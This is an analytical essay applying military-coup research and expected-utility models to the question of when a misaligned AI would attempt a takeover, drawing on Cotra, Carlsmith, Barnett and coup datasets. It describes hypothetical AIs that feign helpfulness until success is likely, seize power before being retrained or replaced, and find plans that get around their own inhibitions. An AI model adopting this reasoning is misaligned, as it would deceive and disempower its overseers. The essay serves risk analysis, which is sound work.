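# What research on military coups can and cannot tell us about when an AI would attempt a takeover

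## What a coup is, and why it is compared with an AI takeover

A coup d'état is an attempt by people inside a state, most often army officers, to remove its ruler illegally. Political scientists have catalogued more than 450 attempts between 1950 and 2010, and have studied who makes them, what conditions favour them and what happens to the people who fail. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also use the word "coup" for AI systems seizing control from the people who oversee them, an event with no historical record. In both cases a trusted insider has to choose between continuing to serve and trying to seize power, and will probably face severe consequences if the attempt fails. If officers' choices follow regular patterns, those patterns might help to predict when an AI would attempt a takeover.

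Whether it can help depends in the first place on what researchers have counted as a coup.

### What counts as a coup attempt

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. Powell and Thyne chose this definition after comparing 14 earlier studies, which disagreed most about who could carry out a coup. Some counted only the armed forces, while one allowed any "organized factions". The definition restricts the target, the perpetrators and the tactics, and each restriction excludes events that newspapers and some earlier scholars have called coups.

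A coup has to target the chief executive. When a handful of Nepalese police revolted against their officers over poor food rations, they never challenged the prime minister, so the event was a mutiny. The same rule excludes much larger events. In December 1964, military leaders in South Vietnam dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested politicians but left the president in office, so Powell and Thyne do not count this as a coup.

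The perpetrators of a coup must come from within the state, which separates a coup from a revolution, a civil war or an invasion. In March 1960 thousands of South Korean students rioted against the government of President Rhee, who eventually resigned. This was a popular uprising, because nobody inside the government had tried to take power. In El Salvador in 1981 the FMLN rebels launched their first major offensive and urged soldiers to defect, but no part of the government joined them, so this was part of a civil war. The overthrow of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 wasn't a coup either, because the Tanzanian army drove him out. A coup can still involve foreign help. The 1953 coup in Iran probably needed the CIA, but Iranians overthrew the prime minister, Mosaddeq.

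Insiders need not be soldiers. Civilian members of a government often start an attempt, and the army decides later whether it will succeed. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led an attempt in 1962 that failed because he could not win enough military support. Powell and Thyne note that a definition limited to soldiers would miss such cases, and so would tend to include more of the successful attempts than the failed ones. That would be a serious flaw when estimating a plotter's chance of success.

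The perpetrator of a coup cannot be the ruler, however, so most coup counts leave out self-coups, in which a leader already in office illegally extends their own power. Khaled el-Azm became premier of Syria in 1962 through a vote of confidence, dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree, all within the constitution. He then tried to take powers that the constitution did not give him. Powell and Thyne exclude that attempt because the leader himself made it, and they removed 52 events of this general kind from their list.

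The tactics used in a coup attempt must be illegal, but they need not be violent. Most coup attempts are bloodless. During mass protests in Thailand in 2008, General Anupong, who had the army behind him, bluntly advised the prime minister to step down. This does not count as a coup attempt because the pressure was lawful.

The attempt also has to be overt, and this condition matters most for the comparison with AI. A coup plot is a conspiracy that the authorities discover or the conspirators abandon before any overt move. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot. Nobody had moved against the government, and nobody can tell whether the officers ever would have. Powell and Thyne exclude plots for practical reasons. The press often overlooks them, and governments have an incentive to invent or exaggerate them to justify repression. Of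 the 809 candidate events they rejected, 167 involved no overt challenge, and most of these were plots and rumours.

The exclusion makes the data cleaner, but it also leaves out most of the officers who considered a coup and decided against it, even though they faced the same choice as those who went ahead. Coup data therefore record decisions to act far better than decisions to wait. An AI that judged its chances too poor and kept working would likewise leave no event to record.

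A successful coup, finally, is an attempt whose perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The men who deposed Gorbachev in August 1991 kept him out for three days, so they failed. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered an alternative from earlier research, which counts a coup as successful if the conspirators install a government of their choice, but it requires knowing what the conspirators wanted. For example, the officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005 held elections and barred members of the military from running, which makes it unclear whether they succeeded by that standard. The seven-day rule avoids this problem but sets a low bar. It shows whether the ruler was removed for at least a week, but very little about whether the plotters achieved their aims. People worried about an AI takeover have a much more lasting kind of success in mind.

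### Misaligned AI, takeover and the trusted insider

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes one way to do this, in which a company gives a large neural network many kinds of task, has people and automatic measures score the results, and uses the scores to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores reflect what the evaluators can see, so a system can earn high marks either by doing what people want or by making them believe that it did. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

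An AI takeover is the seizure of control from humanity by one or more AIs acting for their own goals. Misalignment alone does not imply that an AI would want to take over. The usual argument linking the two depends on what humans would do if they discovered the misalignment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that many kinds of power, including military power, are zero-sum, so an AI that gains them does so at people's expense. People would probably use the power they have to disable or correct a misaligned AI, which gives the AI a reason to take that power away, almost regardless of its final goals. An officer who expects the ruler to dismiss or arrest him has a similar reason to attempt a coup first.

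A plotter needs access as well as a motive, and an AI most closely resembles a military officer in the access it is given. A ruler needs commanders to defend the state, but the authority that lets a general defend the capital also lets him surround it. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, who studies how people could use AI to seize power, says that coup leaders are most often very senior officers, because they already have the authority that a coup requires. A company that wants an AI to run its research is in a similar position to the ruler. The AI needs access to computers, to information and eventually to decisions, and the more access the company withholds, the less work the AI can do. The company therefore cannot remove the danger by keeping the AI out without giving up the work it built the AI to do.

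Cotra's essay describes such a case, in which an imaginary company, Magma, trains a model called Alex. While Alex is in the laboratory, Magma can easily shut it down or restore an older version, so Alex's best course is to appear safe and helpful. Magma then deploys many copies of Alex to automate research, and the copies change technology so quickly that the staff can no longer follow their work in detail. Cotra argues that giving people roughly what they want then no longer serves Alex best, and that Alex "launches a takeover attempt when it expects to succeed". If Magma stops an attempt in time, she expects the company to penalise the behaviour in training, which would probably make Alex more patient and harder to read.

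This theory of timing closely resembles one that a student of coups might propose, in which an insider behaves loyally until a coup is likely to succeed, so the ruler learns little from the loyal behaviour. Cotra thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful systems they can, if this way of training scales up to systems that can advance science by themselves, and if companies take only basic precautions. She assumes the first and third conditions to see the problem clearly, and says explicitly that she is not asserting them as true.

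### Who has drawn the comparison, and for what

Cotra describes a takeover as a "possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems". Powell and Thyne distinguish the two, because an uprising comes from outside the state and a coup from inside. Cotra's scenario has features of both, since the copies of Alex are as numerous as a crowd but hold positions of trust, as officers do. She bases her argument on how training shapes an AI's behaviour and uses "coup" as a name for the outcome. No AI takeover would strictly meet Powell and Thyne's definition, because it would aim at human control in general rather than at one chief executive, and an AI is not a member of a state's elite. The AI would still resemble a coup plotter in being an insider.

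In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin (2025) uses the Chilean coup of 1973 as a precedent for "sudden loss of control", which Chin treats as another name for AI takeover. This is one of six kinds of catastrophic AI risk that Chin matches with historical events. For example, Chin matches biological weapons with the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and cyberattack with the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges.

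On 11 September 1973, the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. Six months earlier, his coalition had won 44 percent of the vote in congressional elections, up from 36 percent in 1970, but Chin writes that he could do little to stop the military from defecting. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years and reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands. Chin takes the case to show that an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful actor with different objectives, and that such a loss is hard to prevent or undo.

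Chin concedes that humans alone carried out the coup in Chile, and claims only that an autonomous, misaligned AI could conceivably orchestrate something similar by coordinating from a distance. Chin adds that this would be worse if the AI gave few signs of its intentions or gained power very fast.

The Chilean coup is a fair illustration, but it is weak evidence about how plotters decide to act. It shows that insiders can seize power suddenly and keep it. A single case, picked because it succeeded, cannot show how often such attempts succeed or why plotters act when they do. The Soviet attempt of 1991, which collapsed within days, would have suggested a different lesson. Chin says that sudden loss of control requires an AI to be competent but not to act intentionally, whereas the officers in Chile plainly did act intentionally. The precedent therefore fits only an AI that decides to take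 over, which is the case that coup research could help us understand.

Other papers borrow less. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the claim that an advanced system is safe, takes the term "coup-proofing" from political science and applies it to arrangements in which AI systems keep one another in check. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on a related theory from economics, principal-agent theory, which studies people who delegate work to someone better informed than they are. The paper warns that the usual remedies (financial rewards, monitoring and penalties) may work poorly on AI agents. The theory suits an AI that cuts corners better than one that attempts a takeover, because an employer who catches a cheating employee can still dismiss him, whereas an overthrown ruler can no longer punish anybody.

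An AI takeover is different from an AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines the latter. Even dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and AI systems loyal to one leader could remove that check. Because a human still decides whether to attempt the coup, the paper can apply coup research, including Powell and Thyne's data, to roughly the kind of actor that research describes. (However, its "executive coup", in which a head of state dismantles the checks on his own power, is a self-coup, which Powell and Thyne exclude.) An AI-enabled coup could also lead to an AI takeover. The paper notes that plotters might unwittingly rely on misaligned AIs, succeed for a while, and then lose power to the AIs. Some writers use the term "AI-enabled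 coup" more broadly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how companies use AI systems internally, lists "the AI system itself" among the possible perpetrators. For predicting an attempt, the difference that matters is whether the goals and risks that enter the decision are the human plotters' or the AI's.

A short search of preprints and the web found no sustained study that applies data on coups to an AI's decisions, though one may exist. The published comparisons described above offer a name, a precedent and a borrowed term for a safety measure, but none uses data on past coups to estimate when an AI would attempt a takeover.

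## The choice to attempt: gains, losses and the break-even probability

An insider deciding whether to seize power has to compare the possible outcomes of an attempt with the life he already has. Economists who study coups usually assume that he weights the value of each outcome by its probability, a method called expected utility. This method gives a simple condition for when an attempt is worth making, which also applies to an AI that compares its options in roughly this way.

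### The break-even probability

Let W be the value of success to the actor, F the value of failure and S the value of staying loyal. Let p be the chance that an attempt would succeed. An attempt is then worth pW + (1 − p)F on average, and the actor does better by attempting when

pW + (1 − p)F > S.

The left side equals F + p(W − F). Subtracting F from both sides and dividing by W − F, which is positive for anyone who prefers success to failure, gives

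p > (S − F) / (W − F).

The right side is the break-even probability, the chance of success above which an attempt is worth more than staying loyal. S − F is what the actor would lose by trying and failing instead of staying loyal, and W − F is how much better success is than failure. The break-even probability therefore shows where the value of staying loyal falls on a scale from failure (0) to success (1). An officer whose career is almost as good as ruling the country needs near certainty before he acts, but the chance he needs approaches zero as the value of his career approaches that of prison.

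Suppose a colonel values a successful coup at 100, a failed one at −100 and his present career at 20. His break-even probability is (20 + 100) / (100 + 100), or 0.6. At that probability the attempt is worth 60 − 40 = 20, the same as his career. He should attempt the coup only if he thinks his chance of success is above 0.6. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling all three values or adding the same amount to each leaves the break-even probability unchanged.

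Changing one value at a time shows which way each term moves the threshold:

| The colonel's situation | W | F | S | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 100 | −100 | 20 | 0.60 |
| He gets a promotion | 100 | −100 | 60 | 0.80 |
| He expects dismissal | 100 | −100 | −20 | 0.40 |
| Failure would mean a comfortable exile | 100 | −20 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Failure would also ruin his family | 100 | −300 | 20 | 0.80 |
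| Success would bring a much larger prize | 300 | −100 | 20 | 0.30 |

A better life under the present ruler raises the threshold, as does a worse punishment, while a larger prize lowers it. One unit of S always moves the threshold further than one unit of F, because the loyal officer receives S for certain and the plotter suffers F only if he fails. In the original case, an extra unit of S raises the threshold by half a percentage point, while making failure one unit worse raises it by about a fifth of a point. (A ruler may still find it cheaper to threaten than to reward.)

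An attempt can become worthwhile because p rises or because the threshold falls. If the presidential guard leaves the capital, p rises. If the colonel hears that he is about to lose his post, S falls, which lowers the threshold, and he may act even though his chance of success has not improved.

If an AI gets nothing from either failure or obedience, F and S are both 0, and its break-even probability is 0 / W, which is zero. Any chance of success is then worth taking, however small, and the size of W doesn't matter as long as it is above zero. The same result holds whenever F and S are equal and W is higher than both. A colonel who expects to be executed whether he stays loyal or fails in a coup is in this position. So is an AI whose developers will train its goals away if it tries and fails, and will replace it on schedule if it obeys.

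Such an AI might still wait if its chances are improving, as Alex does in Cotra's scenario. The prospect of a better attempt later then makes S positive.

### Tullock's officers and what the models omit

Gordon Tullock, an economist who helped to found public choice theory (the study of politics that assumes people act in their own interests), applied this way of thinking to coups. *The paradox of revolution* (Tullock, 1971) starts with popular uprisings. A better government benefits everybody, including those who stayed at home, and one more person in the street barely changes the outcome. If a citizen values the new government at 1,000 and his joining raises the uprising's chance of success by one in a million, his expected gain from joining is 0.001. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* explains that the ruler can also single him out for heavy punishment. People will therefore take part only if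 they expect a large benefit tied to their own participation, such as a post in the new government.

In a passage quoted in *Coup-Proofing, Military Defection, and the Arab Spring*, Tullock concludes that the most common revolutionaries will be senior officials, because they have a particularly good chance of winning (a high p) and can be fairly sure of high rank afterwards (a high W). But they usually also have more to lose, since a chief of staff already lives well (a high S), so seniority alone does not determine who has the lowest break-even probability.

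In *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, Apolte (2015) reconstructs Tullock's account with a model that contains the break-even formula as a special case. A disloyal person gains G if the government falls and suffers a penalty if it survives, while a loyal person gets zero either way. Setting W to G, F to minus the penalty and S to zero gives the same condition as before. Apolte endorses Tullock's conclusions that how badly a population lives does not determine how likely it is to overthrow its government, and that a dictator has to satisfy the few people who could remove him.

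In Apolte's model, the government's chance of survival depends on how many others each person expects to be disloyal. Once that number passes a critical level, each defection makes the next one safer, and a revolt can spread without anyone planning it. A coup plotter's estimate of p, the probability of success, is therefore partly a belief about other people's beliefs. It can rise suddenly even if everyone's pay, rank and fear of prison stay the same.

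Apolte's model also allows for people who rebel for the satisfaction of taking part, which they get even if the revolt fails. Tullock doubted that this mattered much. To include it in the formula, we add the value of that satisfaction to both W and F. If the colonel's pride in having tried is worth 30 to him, his threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.45.

The value of staying loyal is hard to capture in a single variable. *A Public Choice Approach to Military Coups d'Etat* (Zablotsky, 1992) models an officer who can support a coup, help to suppress it, or stay neutral, and who chooses how strongly to act. If the coup succeeds, the officer receives a private payoff that depends on what he did, such as promotion or forced retirement, and a payoff that every officer shares, such as a bigger army budget. If it fails, the government rewards those who helped to suppress it and punishes those who joined.

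Suppose that promotion is worth 60, the bigger budget 40 and punishment −100, and that nothing changes for a neutral officer if the coup fails. If the coup cannot happen without its leader, he gets neither benefit by staying loyal, so his threshold is 100/200, or 0.5. A follower whose participation makes no difference to the outcome gets the bigger budget from a successful coup whether or not he joins. Only the promotion counts as a gain from joining, so his threshold is 100/160, or about 0.63. Two officers with the same preferences and prospects can therefore need different probabilities of success because the coup depends on only one of them.

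Zablotsky's main purpose was to add civilians, whom Tullock had left out. He cites a count showing that only 24 percent of the governments formed after coups over a 30-year period consisted entirely of army officers. Civilian groups that back a coup can raise p. Groups that stand to lose from it mostly stay passive, he argues, because resisting requires sacrifices and no single group expects to change the result. He looked at protests, strikes, riots and armed attacks around four Latin American coups between 1968 and 1976 and found no increase when the coups occurred or in the year after. He admits that this doesn't necessarily mean people agreed with the coups, since resisting a military government is very dangerous.

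Political scientists make a similar distinction between wanting a coup and being able to carry one out. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, sorts coup-proofing, the measures rulers take to prevent coups, by whether it reduces the military's willingness to attempt one or its ability. Willingness corresponds to the threshold and ability to p. Powell found that coup-proofing generally works, but his article of the same year, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, points out that giving an army more resources raises both the threshold and p, because it makes the soldiers more content and more capable. If the colonel has a 55 percent chance of success, he is just short of the 60 percent he needs. A generous budget raises S to 40 and his threshold to 70 percent. But if the new equipment also raises his chance of success to 75 percent, he now exceeds the threshold, and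 the budget has made a coup attempt worthwhile for him.

*An Economic Theory of Leadership Turnover* (Gallego and Pitchik 2003) presents a mathematical model in which a dictator depends on a group of "kingmakers", any of whom might depose and replace him. His policies determine what they get by leaving him in office, so he has a reason to keep S high enough to prevent a coup. But a bad enough shock, such as one caused by an economic crisis, makes it too costly for even a talented dictator to keep the kingmakers loyal.

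None of these models has a separate term for an officer who expects to win, would gain by winning, and refuses because he thinks a coup is wrong. This simplification may be tolerable in research on officers, but it matters more for AI because developers try to train their systems to refuse in this way.

### Carlsmith's framework for AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a framework for this decision in a 2024 post on AI takeover, and extended it in 2025 to any AI that "goes rogue", meaning it seeks power in harmful ways its developers did not intend. He thinks writers on AI risk, himself included, have relied too loosely on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for a very wide range of goals. Nearly everyone would find more money useful, but most employees don't rob their employers. Whether an AI would go rogue depends on how its best rogue option compares with its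 best alternative.

Carlsmith illustrates the comparison with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. If she fails, she might just be unable to break in, or she might go to prison. Leaving aside any scruples she has about lying and stealing, the formula implies that at even odds she should try only if becoming a rich fugitive would improve her life by more than failure would, on average, worsen it.

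He names each consideration, and most correspond to a letter in the formula. Ambition is how much the AI wants the power it would gain, which is the main part of W. Failure aversion is how much it dislikes the worlds in which it tries and fails, which sets F. "Non-rogue satisfaction" is S, how good the best alternative to going rogue is by the AI's own standards. The AI's estimate of its chances is p.

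Inhibition, however, has no place in the formula. Carlsmith uses the word for how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as deceiving people or hurting them. This is an attitude to the means, whereas W, F and S are values of outcomes. If the AI treats its dislike as a cost, I, that it pays whether the attempt succeeds or fails, we can extend the formula:

p > (S − F + I) / (W − F).

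A colonel with scruples worth 30 would then need a 75 percent chance instead of 60. The change matters more for the AI with nothing to lose. With F and S at zero, its threshold rises from zero to I / W. If it values control at 100 and puts its dislike of the necessary deception and violence at 30, it will not act on a chance below 30 percent. If its inhibition is an absolute rule rather than something it weighs against the gains, no chance of success is high enough.

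The formula also leaves out the number of paths available to the AI, because it evaluates one plan at a time. An AI would compare every plan it could think of and pick the best, so having more paths tends to raise p. More paths can also weaken the effect of inhibition. An AI that won't lie to people may find a plan that involves no lying, or none that it recognises as lying. Because of this "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, an inhibition that weighs heavily against the obvious plan may have almost no effect on an unusual one.

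The calculation also assumes a certain kind of actor. According to Carlsmith, the AI must make plans and stick to them, consider rogue plans at all, and care about results far enough ahead to use the power it would gain. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes might find extra computing power useful but have no time to steal it. Coup researchers can assume that a colonel meets these conditions. Carlsmith expects future AI agents to meet them, or come close, by default, because companies want systems that can carry out long, complicated projects.

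He is much less sure that the incentives will favour going rogue. On his reading, the traditional argument that they will assumes an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it would succeed in taking over if it tried. He considers a slightly stronger case, in which the AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Then p is close to 1, so the AI can ignore how bad failure would be, and it can probably find a path that avoids its inhibitions. The condition reduces to W > S, so the AI only has to prefer control to the best alternative by any margin. If p is well below 1, the argument depends on the actual values of F, S and I, which can't be derived from a general claim that power is useful.

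### Could trade be worth more than takeover?

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, disputes the claim that an AI would attempt a takeover if it were easy. He expects misaligned AIs to pursue their goals by campaigning for legal rights, taking jobs and trading their labour for property. He argues that both sides gain from specialisation, so an AI could become very rich without fighting anybody, whereas a takeover would destroy resources and might fail. He adds that people too weak to resist a takeover would also pose little threat, so the AI would gain less by defeating them.

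The argument draws on research on war. According to a commenter on the forum post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, many social scientists think that rational parties usually lose more and risk more by going to war than by trading, provided they are well informed and able to negotiate. In Gallego and Pitchik's model, a dictator relies on a similar bargain with his kingmakers, but the bargain sometimes fails.

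In the formula's terms, Barnett claims that S is high. In the strongest version of the claim, S exceeds W, so the break-even probability is above 1 and even a guaranteed takeover would not be worth attempting.

Several replies dispute his estimate of W. For an AI capable of building power stations around stars, the losses from a war on Earth and a 50-year delay while it rebuilt would be small compared with what it stood to gain. Even weak humans would threaten it as long as they could build new AIs with different goals, because they could create a serious rival.

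Other critics think S would be close to zero. If an AI shares no goals with humans, a future they direct may contain almost nothing it values, and they may be unable to credibly promise it a share. A government that still controlled the police and the army might seize any property the AI acquired. A misaligned AI might also expect its developers to replace it soon with a better-aligned system, which would give it a reason to use any advantage before it loses it. Barnett has conceded that this last problem is real, and that it is a stronger argument for expecting a sudden, violent takeover than the others he has heard. He hopes that flexible institutions, including legal rights for AIs, would give them an acceptable alternative.

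Suppose all the resources at stake are worth 100. If the AI stays peaceful, humans keep an amount h and the AI gets the rest, so S is 100 − h. A takeover wastes an amount c, which includes whatever humans would have produced through trade, so a successful one leaves the AI with W = 100 − c. A failed takeover leaves it with nothing. The break-even probability is therefore (100 − h) / (100 − c).

Take c as 20. If humans would keep 99, the AI should attempt a takeover at any chance above about 1 percent. If they would keep half, it needs about 63 percent. If they would keep only 10, even certain success is not worth it, because the war would waste more than the AI could seize. Now suppose the critics are right that the war would cost next to nothing, and set c at 0.1. An AI that could peacefully obtain 90 would still need a 90 percent chance before it attempted to take the last 10. (These sums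 count every unit of resources as equally valuable. An AI that cared less about each further unit would need better odds.)

Both sides can therefore be right, but about different AIs. Barnett's strong claim is that a takeover would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed. This holds only where h is smaller than c, as it would be for an AI that is going to own nearly everything anyway. His weaker claim covers many more cases, since an AI with a good and secure peaceful future would refuse a risky takeover even if the losses from war were small. The critics who put S near zero don't have to assume that the AI is powerful, because even a small chance of success would be enough to tempt it. The traditional argument doesn't assume that S is near zero, but it requires p to be close to 1.

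Barnett's case is weakest for an AI that has no property or legal rights and expects its developers to replace it. That description fits today's AI systems better than his picture of wealthy AI traders does. Such an AI would have a low break-even probability. Its main restraints would be a poor chance of success, its inhibitions, or the hope of a better opportunity later.

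## How often coups are tried and how often they succeed

The break-even formula compares a plotter's chance of success with the chance he needs. About half of all recorded coup attempts since the Second World War succeeded, but plotters choose when to act, so an officer picked at random would probably have had a much worse chance. The success rate is also weaker evidence than it seems of how high a chance plotters require before they act.

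### The main counts

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. They have kept adding to their list, and *coups and regimes*, a self-published study that uses their data up to 2023, gives 491 attempts and 245 successes.

The Cline Center at the University of Illinois maintains a larger list, the *Coup d'État Project*. Version 2.2.2 covers 1945 to early 2026 and contains 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54 percent if we leave out the conspiracies and 41 percent if we count them as failures.

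| List | Period | Events | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, original | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Powell and Thyne, updated | 1950–2023 | 491 | 245 | 49.9% |
| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |
| Cline Center, with conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 472 | 40.7% |

Chin, Carter and Wright (*The Varieties of Coups D'état*, 2021) built a third dataset, Colpus, because no global list recorded who the plotters were and what they wanted. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (Chin and Kirkpatrick, 2023) gives regional totals from an updated version. These add up to 593 attempts between 1946 and 2022, about a hundred more than Powell and Thyne have for nearly the same years.

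### Where and when plotters try

Africa had 169 of the 457 attempts in Powell and Thyne's original data, the Americas 145, the Middle East 72, Asia 59 and Europe 12. Success rates differ much less than these totals. Outside Europe, they range from 46 percent in the Middle East to 56 percent in Asia. Europe's rate is 33 percent, based on only four successes in twelve attempts.

Coup attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, rose again in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, and otherwise declined. Worldwide, there were 12 successful coups in 1963 and another 12 in 1966. By the 2000s attempts were much rarer, but a larger share succeeded. Powell and Thyne count 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010, of which 12 succeeded.

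Chin and Kirkpatrick's figures for Africa show the decline and the recent reversal:

| Period | Attempts in Africa | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decade, 1960s to 1990s | 37 to 44 | 16 to 26 | at least 36% |
| 2000s | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| 2010s | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| August 2020 to November 2022 | 11 | 7 | 64% |

At the peak in the 1960s, nearly 30 percent of African states had experienced a coup attempt within the previous two years. The share fell below 2 percent in 2018, a year with no attempts in Africa, and then rose to 13 percent by the end of 2022. The new wave was almost entirely African. Between the start of the pandemic and the end of 2022, Chin and Kirkpatrick count only one coup outside the continent, in Myanmar in 2021.

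*Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) counts eleven coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025, including those in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists ten successful coups over roughly the same five years. The one it leaves out is Chad, where a military council took over in April 2021 after the president died. Powell counts Chad as a success, according to Index on Censorship, and he counts eight successes in 13 attempts in Africa from 2021 to 2023.

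There are so few events that dropping one doubtful case, Chad, from Powell's tally lowers the success rate from 62 to 58 percent. The high rates since 2020 could easily be chance, so they are weak evidence that coups have become easier.

### How the rules for counting change the rate

Under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule, some brief seizures of power count as failures. In December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had taken control, but the government had regained it a day later, as allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* reports. The rule also makes new entries provisional for a week, as Powell and Thyne noted when they added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

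The success rate would be lower if plotters had to hold power for longer to count as successful. Lieutenant-Colonel Damiba overthrew the president of Burkina Faso in January 2022, and other officers removed him that September. Both coups count as successes, but Damiba's would not if the plotters had to stay in power for a year. An AI takeover usually means lasting control, and the share of coup attempts that achieve that is probably below 50 percent.

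Counting plots has a larger effect on the success rate. Including them makes sense if the question is what happens to people who start conspiring, since an arrest before the first overt move is a failure for them. But governments may have invented some of the recorded plots. If half of the Cline Center's 281 conspiracies were invented, the success rate with the real ones included would be 46 percent. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coups d'Etat 1946-2021* deals with this by listing plotted and alleged coups separately. None of these lists can include plots that their members abandoned and nobody discovered, so even 41 percent may be too high for everyone who ever conspired.

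The measured success rate of coups depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists into 1,259 alleged coups and rejected 809 of them, or 64 percent. The remaining 450, plus seven new cases, make up their 457 attempts. For 171 of the rejected events, they found no evidence that anything had happened. Another 139 had no exact date and came from years in which the same country had several attempts, so many were probably duplicates. Restoring only the 167 rejected events that lacked an overt challenge, and counting them all as failures, would lower the success rate from 50 to 36 percent.

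Some real failures are probably missing too, because a government can put down a small attempt before foreign reporters hear of it, whereas a change of ruler makes international news. Powell and Thyne relied heavily on the *New York Times* and other Western media. They tested whether the events they could not verify clustered in particular regions or periods and found no statistically significant pattern, but those tests did not measure whether failures are more likely than successes to go unrecorded.

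The Cline Center's revisions suggest that failed coups are undercounted. An earlier version of its data, which ran to the end of 2023, listed 443 realized coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies. The list has since grown by 161 events, a net increase of 29 realized coups, 56 failed attempts and 76 conspiracies. Cline Center researchers found 113 of the 161 by reviewing other lists, including the cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded. Excluding conspiracies, the success rate fell from 56 to 54 percent.

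Even so, the Cline Center's rate remains above Powell and Thyne's, probably because the two projects count different things. The Cline Center counts attempts to overthrow any branch of a national government, including attempts by rebels and self-coups, which it calls auto-coups. It classes the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an auto-coup and a "dissident coup". A ruler who moves against his own parliament starts with far more power than a colonel, so including self-coups may well raise the success rate.

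### What a 50 percent success rate implies about plotters

Even if the true success rate for overt coup attempts is close to 50 percent, a typical officer does not have an even chance of overthrowing his government. The data have a selection effect because they leave out officers who held back.

*coups and regimes* acknowledges that attempts are selective, but still uses the success rate to support a further claim. It assumes that a plotter gains about as much from a successful coup as he loses from a failed one, and that staying loyal has a value of zero. The break-even probability is then 50 percent, and the paper treats the observed success rate of 49.9 percent as encouraging. However, the break-even probability is the lowest chance a plotter would accept, while the success rate is an average over all attempts, including those with excellent chances. If nobody acted on less than an even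 chance, and some had much better chances, clearly more than half of attempts should succeed.

A simple model shows how far the success rate among coup attempts can be from the break-even probability at which plotters act. Suppose coup opportunities have different chances of success, p, between 0 and 1. Every potential plotter judges p correctly and acts whenever it exceeds the same break-even probability, t. The success rate among attempts is then the average of p over the opportunities where p exceeds t.

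Suppose plotters act only when their chance of success is at least t. If opportunities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of success among attempts is halfway between t and 1, or (1 + t)/2. This equals 50 percent only when t is zero, which means plotters act on every opportunity, however poor. That would be rational only if failure were no worse for them than staying loyal.

It is more realistic to assume that good opportunities are scarce, since rulers try to prevent them. Let their number fall in a straight line as p rises, reaching zero at p = 1. On a graph, the opportunities above t form a triangle that is tallest at t, and the average of such a triangle lies a third of the way along its base. The success rate is therefore

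t + (1 − t)/3 = (1 + 2t)/3.

Setting this equal to one half gives t = 0.25. Plotters would accept a one-in-four chance of success, even though half of their attempts succeed. In the break-even formula, the value of staying loyal would be only a quarter of the way from the value of failure to the value of success.

The same model estimates that the average coup opportunity has a 33 percent chance of success, while those that officers turn down average only 12 percent. Half of all attempted coups succeed, but an officer who held back and took that rate as his own chance would overestimate it about fourfold.

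If each country-year (one country observed for one year) counts as one opportunity, the straight line predicts too many attempts. With t at 0.25, plotters would take 56 percent of their opportunities, but *coups and regimes* reports attempts in only about 4 percent of country-years. Opportunities with a good chance of success must then be much rarer than the line implies. One curve that fits both the attempt rate and the success rate makes the number of opportunities proportional to (1 − p)⁵, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. It implies a break-even probability of about 0.42.

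| How opportunities thin out as p rises | Implied break-even probability | Share of opportunities taken | Average chance in those refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 100% | none refused |
| In a straight line | 0.25 | 56% | 12% |
| Steeply, as (1 − p)⁵ | 0.42 | 4% | 13% |

Nobody knows the real curve, and a country-year might contain several opportunities or none, so we cannot work out the break-even probability from the success rate alone. We can, however, set an upper limit on its average among plotters who act. If they judge their chances correctly, each has at least the chance of success he needs, so their average break-even probability cannot be above the success rate of 50 percent. This holds even if some need far better odds than others. It does not apply to officers who stayed loyal, who might have needed a 90 percent chance or refused at any odds.

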